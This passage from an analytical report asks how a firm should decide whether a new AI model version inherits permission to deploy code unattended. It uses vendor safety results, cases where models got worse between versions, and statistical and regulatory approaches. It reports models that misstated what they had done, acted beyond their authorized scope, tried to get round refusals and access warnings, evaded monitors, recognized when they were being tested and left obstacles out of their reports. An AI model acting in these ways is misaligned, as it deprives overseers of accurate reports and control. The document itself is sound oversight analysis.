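Vendors replace models faster than a firm can build a track record, which takes months or years. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card (its safety report on a new model) for GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later. At 500 deployments a year, the firm makes about 100 in 75 days, half of what it needs for even the smallest exception. No current version of Model A would ever qualify if each had to start from nothing, but if each inherited everything, models that nobody at the firm had tried would be allowed to deploy unattended on the strength of its tests of version 2.

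### "This version or later"

A rule that grants permissions to "version 2 or later" also grants them to models that did not exist when the rule was written. Auto mode uses such a rule, "Opus 4.6 or later". In September, Anthropic's list for the major clouds covered Opus 4.7 and later versions, but only Sonnet 5 itself. By November, the Sonnet entry had become "Sonnet 5 or later".

Anthropic can write an "or later" rule more safely than its customers can, because it can test a model before release, leave it off the list, or turn auto mode off from its own servers. A customer who writes "or later" is predicting another company's future work. The customer also has to decide what "later" means, since vendors choose their own version numbers and sell several lines at once. For example, GPT-6.2 Sol has a higher number than GPT-6 Astra but belongs to a different line.

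An exact rule avoids these problems but keeps people on the old model until someone tests the new one. It also encourages engineers who are tired of approval prompts to avoid them by choosing version 2, even if version 3 is safer.

Newer models often are safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on several tests that matter for tool permissions.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
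|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections that succeeded, OpenAI's own attacks | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Prompt injections that succeeded within 15 attempts, Gray Swan's attacks (Astra with safeguards on) | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Runs that tried to get past a refusal by Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Runs that looked for a way around a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful outcomes in simulated office work, with no instruction about when to ask | 18.8% | 3.4% |
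| The same, with the standard instruction | 8.0% | 3.0% |

In the office tests, Astra without the instruction did better than Sol with it, so changing the model helped more than adding the safeguard. A firm that had pinned Sol would have gone without that improvement until it finished re-testing.

The first row probably makes Astra look better than it is, because OpenAI trained it against the same kind of automated attacker it used in the test. Gray Swan's result is more independent and shows a smaller improvement, though allowing fifteen attempts also narrows the gap between models. OpenAI warns that a test without failures does not prove the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

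### When the successor is worse

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it abandoned the release over safety concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. The company said the model had fallen a little short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

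Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in both honesty and "scope authorization". It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It would also continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

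Those are two of the worst faults an agent running unattended could have. The model was also better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, so the firm would have had good reason to deploy it. A rule for "GPT-6 Astra or later" would have covered it on its first day.

OpenAI caught the problem, which is some evidence that a vendor's release tests protect customers who write open-ended rules. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision to scrap the model but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The firm has a narrower reason for concern, because a vendor decides whether a model is fit for general release, not whether it is fit to deploy the firm's code unsupervised. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after finding it more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond the user's intent in coding tasks.

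Released models regress often enough that the firm should expect it. The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6.2, as summarized in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get help that the model would normally refuse.

| Change of version | What got worse | What improved or stayed the same | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant | Resistance to known jailbreaks, though grading errors explain part of the drop | The Thinking version of GPT-5.2 resisted them better than its predecessor | OpenAI |
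| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 | Staying within the user's intent in coding tasks | The absolute rate of overstepping was still low | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | How much monitors can learn from the model's written reasoning | Prompt injection, scope and honesty | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Mentioning known obstacles in its reports, resistance to jailbreaks, and openness to monitoring in some tests | Most other alignment tests | Mowshowitz |

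All four examples come from OpenAI, which publishes such comparisons in detail, so they don't show that its models regress more often than other companies' models.

A new version can improve on most tests and still get worse at the one thing a permission depends on. For example, if the firm replaces approvals with a report after each deployment, a model that leaves known obstacles out of its reports is a poor candidate, however well it resists attack. If the firm relies on monitoring, the third row matters more. GPT-6 Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI's researchers instructed it to. Astra was also the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, so its mistakes could do more damage than Sol's, even if they are rarer.

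Better scores may also mean less than they used to. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, so he interprets similar scores as a decline. This is a serious concern for tests of overstepping but probably less serious for prompt injection, because a model that notices a planted instruction and ignores it has done what the firm wants.

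### Counting the old record at a discount

The firm can give version 3 partial credit for version 2's record. Suppose version 2 has 3,000 clean runs, most of them replayed deployments in a test environment. Let n be the number of those runs, w the weight that the firm gives each one, and m the number of clean runs that version 3 has completed itself. By the zero-failure rule from the previous section, the upper bound on version 3's failure rate is about

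3 / (wn + m)

At full weight, the 3,000 runs give a bound of 0.1%. If the firm gives them one tenth of their weight, they count as 300 runs and the bound is about 1%. Bayesian statisticians use the same method, called a power prior, to borrow data from earlier clinical trials.

The next table applies this to the first two stages of the firm's exception. With the same invented costs as before, those stages required 204 clean runs for releases that could cost at most $500, and 2,040 for releases that could cost $5,000.

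| Weight on version 2's runs | Bound for version 3 before any runs of its own | Further clean runs for the $500 stage | Further clean runs for the $5,000 stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0 | 540 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0 | 1,740 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 54 | 1,890 |
| 0 | None | 204 | 2,040 |

If version 2's clean runs are given a weight of one tenth, version 3 has enough credit for the smallest releases immediately but needs 1,740 clean runs of its own for the next stage. The weight therefore determines how soon version 3 reaches each stage. Choosing it requires judgement because it depends on how similar the two versions are, which testing version 2 alone cannot show.

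Three kinds of evidence can help the firm set the weight. The vendor may disclose whether it made version 3 by training version 2 further or built it on a new base, and further training would usually justify a higher weight. The firm can also replay a few hundred of version 2's sessions and count how often version 3 would make the same tool call at the same point. If it has run the same tests on several versions, it can check how well each version's results predicted the next one's. Sol's results would have predicted Astra's badly, which is a reason for a low weight even though the error would have been on the safe side.

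The version number is a poor guide to whether permissions should carry over. Results on scope improved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6, which looks like a large step, but got worse from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1, which looks like a small one.

A single weight also misses part of the risk. The firm may believe that most updates are harmless and a few are much worse. Suppose there is a 90% chance that version 3 causes harm once in 1,000 deployments, as version 2 does, and a 10% chance that it causes harm once in 50. After 100 clean deployments, the chance that version 3 is the bad kind is

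0.1 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰) ≈ 0.016

So 100 runs, about as many as the firm makes between releases, cut the estimated chance of a large regression from 10% to under 2%. They provide almost no evidence about whether the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, so the firm still has to rely on the old record for that. They would also miss a regression that appears only under attack, which needs separate tests.

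The discount should apply only to good records. Version 3 should inherit any restriction on version 2 in full, just as Composer 2 should inherit any restriction on Kimi K2.5.

### How regulators treat a changed model

Regulators face the same choice when a company changes a model they have already reviewed or made rules for. Three of them have adopted quite different tests.

Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission describes this threshold as indicative. It is easy to apply before anyone has tested the model, but it doesn't measure how much the model's behavior has changed. By Cursor's account of its training, Composer 2 would be well above the threshold,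 while the ten-example fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo would be far below it. The threshold also doesn't apply when a developer trains its own model further, because the guidelines generally treat that as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The US Food and Drug Administration lets medical device makers agree on future changes with it in advance. Under guidance the agency finalized in December 2024, the maker submits a plan describing the intended changes, how it will test each one, and their expected effect on benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

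Bank supervisors have relied more on judgement. US guidance from 2011 asked banks to revalidate a model after a material change, but set no numerical threshold for "material". It expected people independent of the model's developers to do the validation. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) describes material change as part of a risk discipline separate from transaction controls. The paper's control system for finance agents pins model versions and can trigger a re-evaluation, but it can't determine whether the new model is fit for its purpose.

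The FDA's approach is closest to what the firm needs. Like an "or later" rule, a change plan approves a version that doesn't exist yet, but the approval takes effect only if that version passes tests both sides chose beforehand. The firm could also add an independent reviewer, as banks do, because the team that wants version 3 shouldn't decide whether it passed.

### A change plan for the deployment exception

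The firm can write its plan while version 2 is still in use. The exception names version 2 exactly, so version 3 starts without it. A new label, a new hash of the weights, a notice that version 2 will retire or a major change to the harness triggers the plan. In the system by Gong, Samawi and Medda, each authorization also records an expiry time and the version of the policy that produced it, so it fails once the policy changes. Their system accepted none of 36 simulated attacks, including some that used an out-of-date policy, while a variant that ran its checks before the final step accepted 20. The test used no live model, so it shows only that the mechanism works as designed.

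The firm first runs a fixed set of tests on both versions, in its own harness and at the same settings. Old results are not a safe substitute for running version 2 again. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a rate of 48% on a test of whether a model would attack systems outside its task, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort on what appears to be the same test. OpenAI also revised some of its alignment tests after Astra's release and reran Astra on the revised versions.

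The tests should include replayed deployments with planted faults, hostile bug reports and instructions that leave the scope unclear. They should be hard enough for version 2 to fail sometimes, because a test that both versions always pass can't show which is worse. If version 2 oversteps in 3% of such runs, about 320 runs of each version give the firm an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 8%. The firm should set the pass mark before it sees any results.

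If version 3 passes, it starts real work with an engineer approving every deployment. OpenAI did something similar with Astra inside the company. It required the model to pass alignment tests first, then restricted its deployment for a period before making it widely available as a coding agent.

Version 2 can keep its exception during this period, unless the firm has found a serious weakness in it. Version 3 can work on the same bug reports while the harness records its proposed deployments without carrying them out. This costs more in model fees, but the firm doesn't have to choose between using an untested model and going back to approving everything. After 100 proposed deployments in which the engineers would have found nothing to reject, version 3 could begin with the $500 releases. It would move to the $5,000 stage when its own runs and the discounted ones together reached 2,040, and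 an engineer would still review one in ten deployments at random.

The gate should automatically require approval for version 3's deployments again after any harmful deployment, a failed identity test, a vendor's warning about the model or a missed date for re-testing. This will sometimes restrict a good model. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful deployment in a year with 500 deployments is about 39%. The firm should accept this because approvals are a small burden while someone investigates, and the failure may be the first sign of a regression.

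Withdrawing a permission must also affect sessions that are already running. Before version 2.1.251 of Claude Code, a session in auto mode stayed in that mode until it ended, even if an administrator had disabled the mode. From that version on, a running session leaves auto mode when the administrator's setting reaches it. Under the older behavior, an agent that works for hours at a time could have made several more deployments after the firm had decided to stop them.

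The firm also needs a fallback. It can return to version 2 only if the vendor still serves it and version 2 has kept its own exception. Otherwise the work goes to engineers, who may not have approved a deployment for months. Gong, Samawi and Medda recommend specifying a manual process before an outage, so that nobody improvises a way around the controls. For the firm, that means naming the engineers who will take over approvals and having them review enough deployments in ordinary weeks that they can still recognize a bad one.
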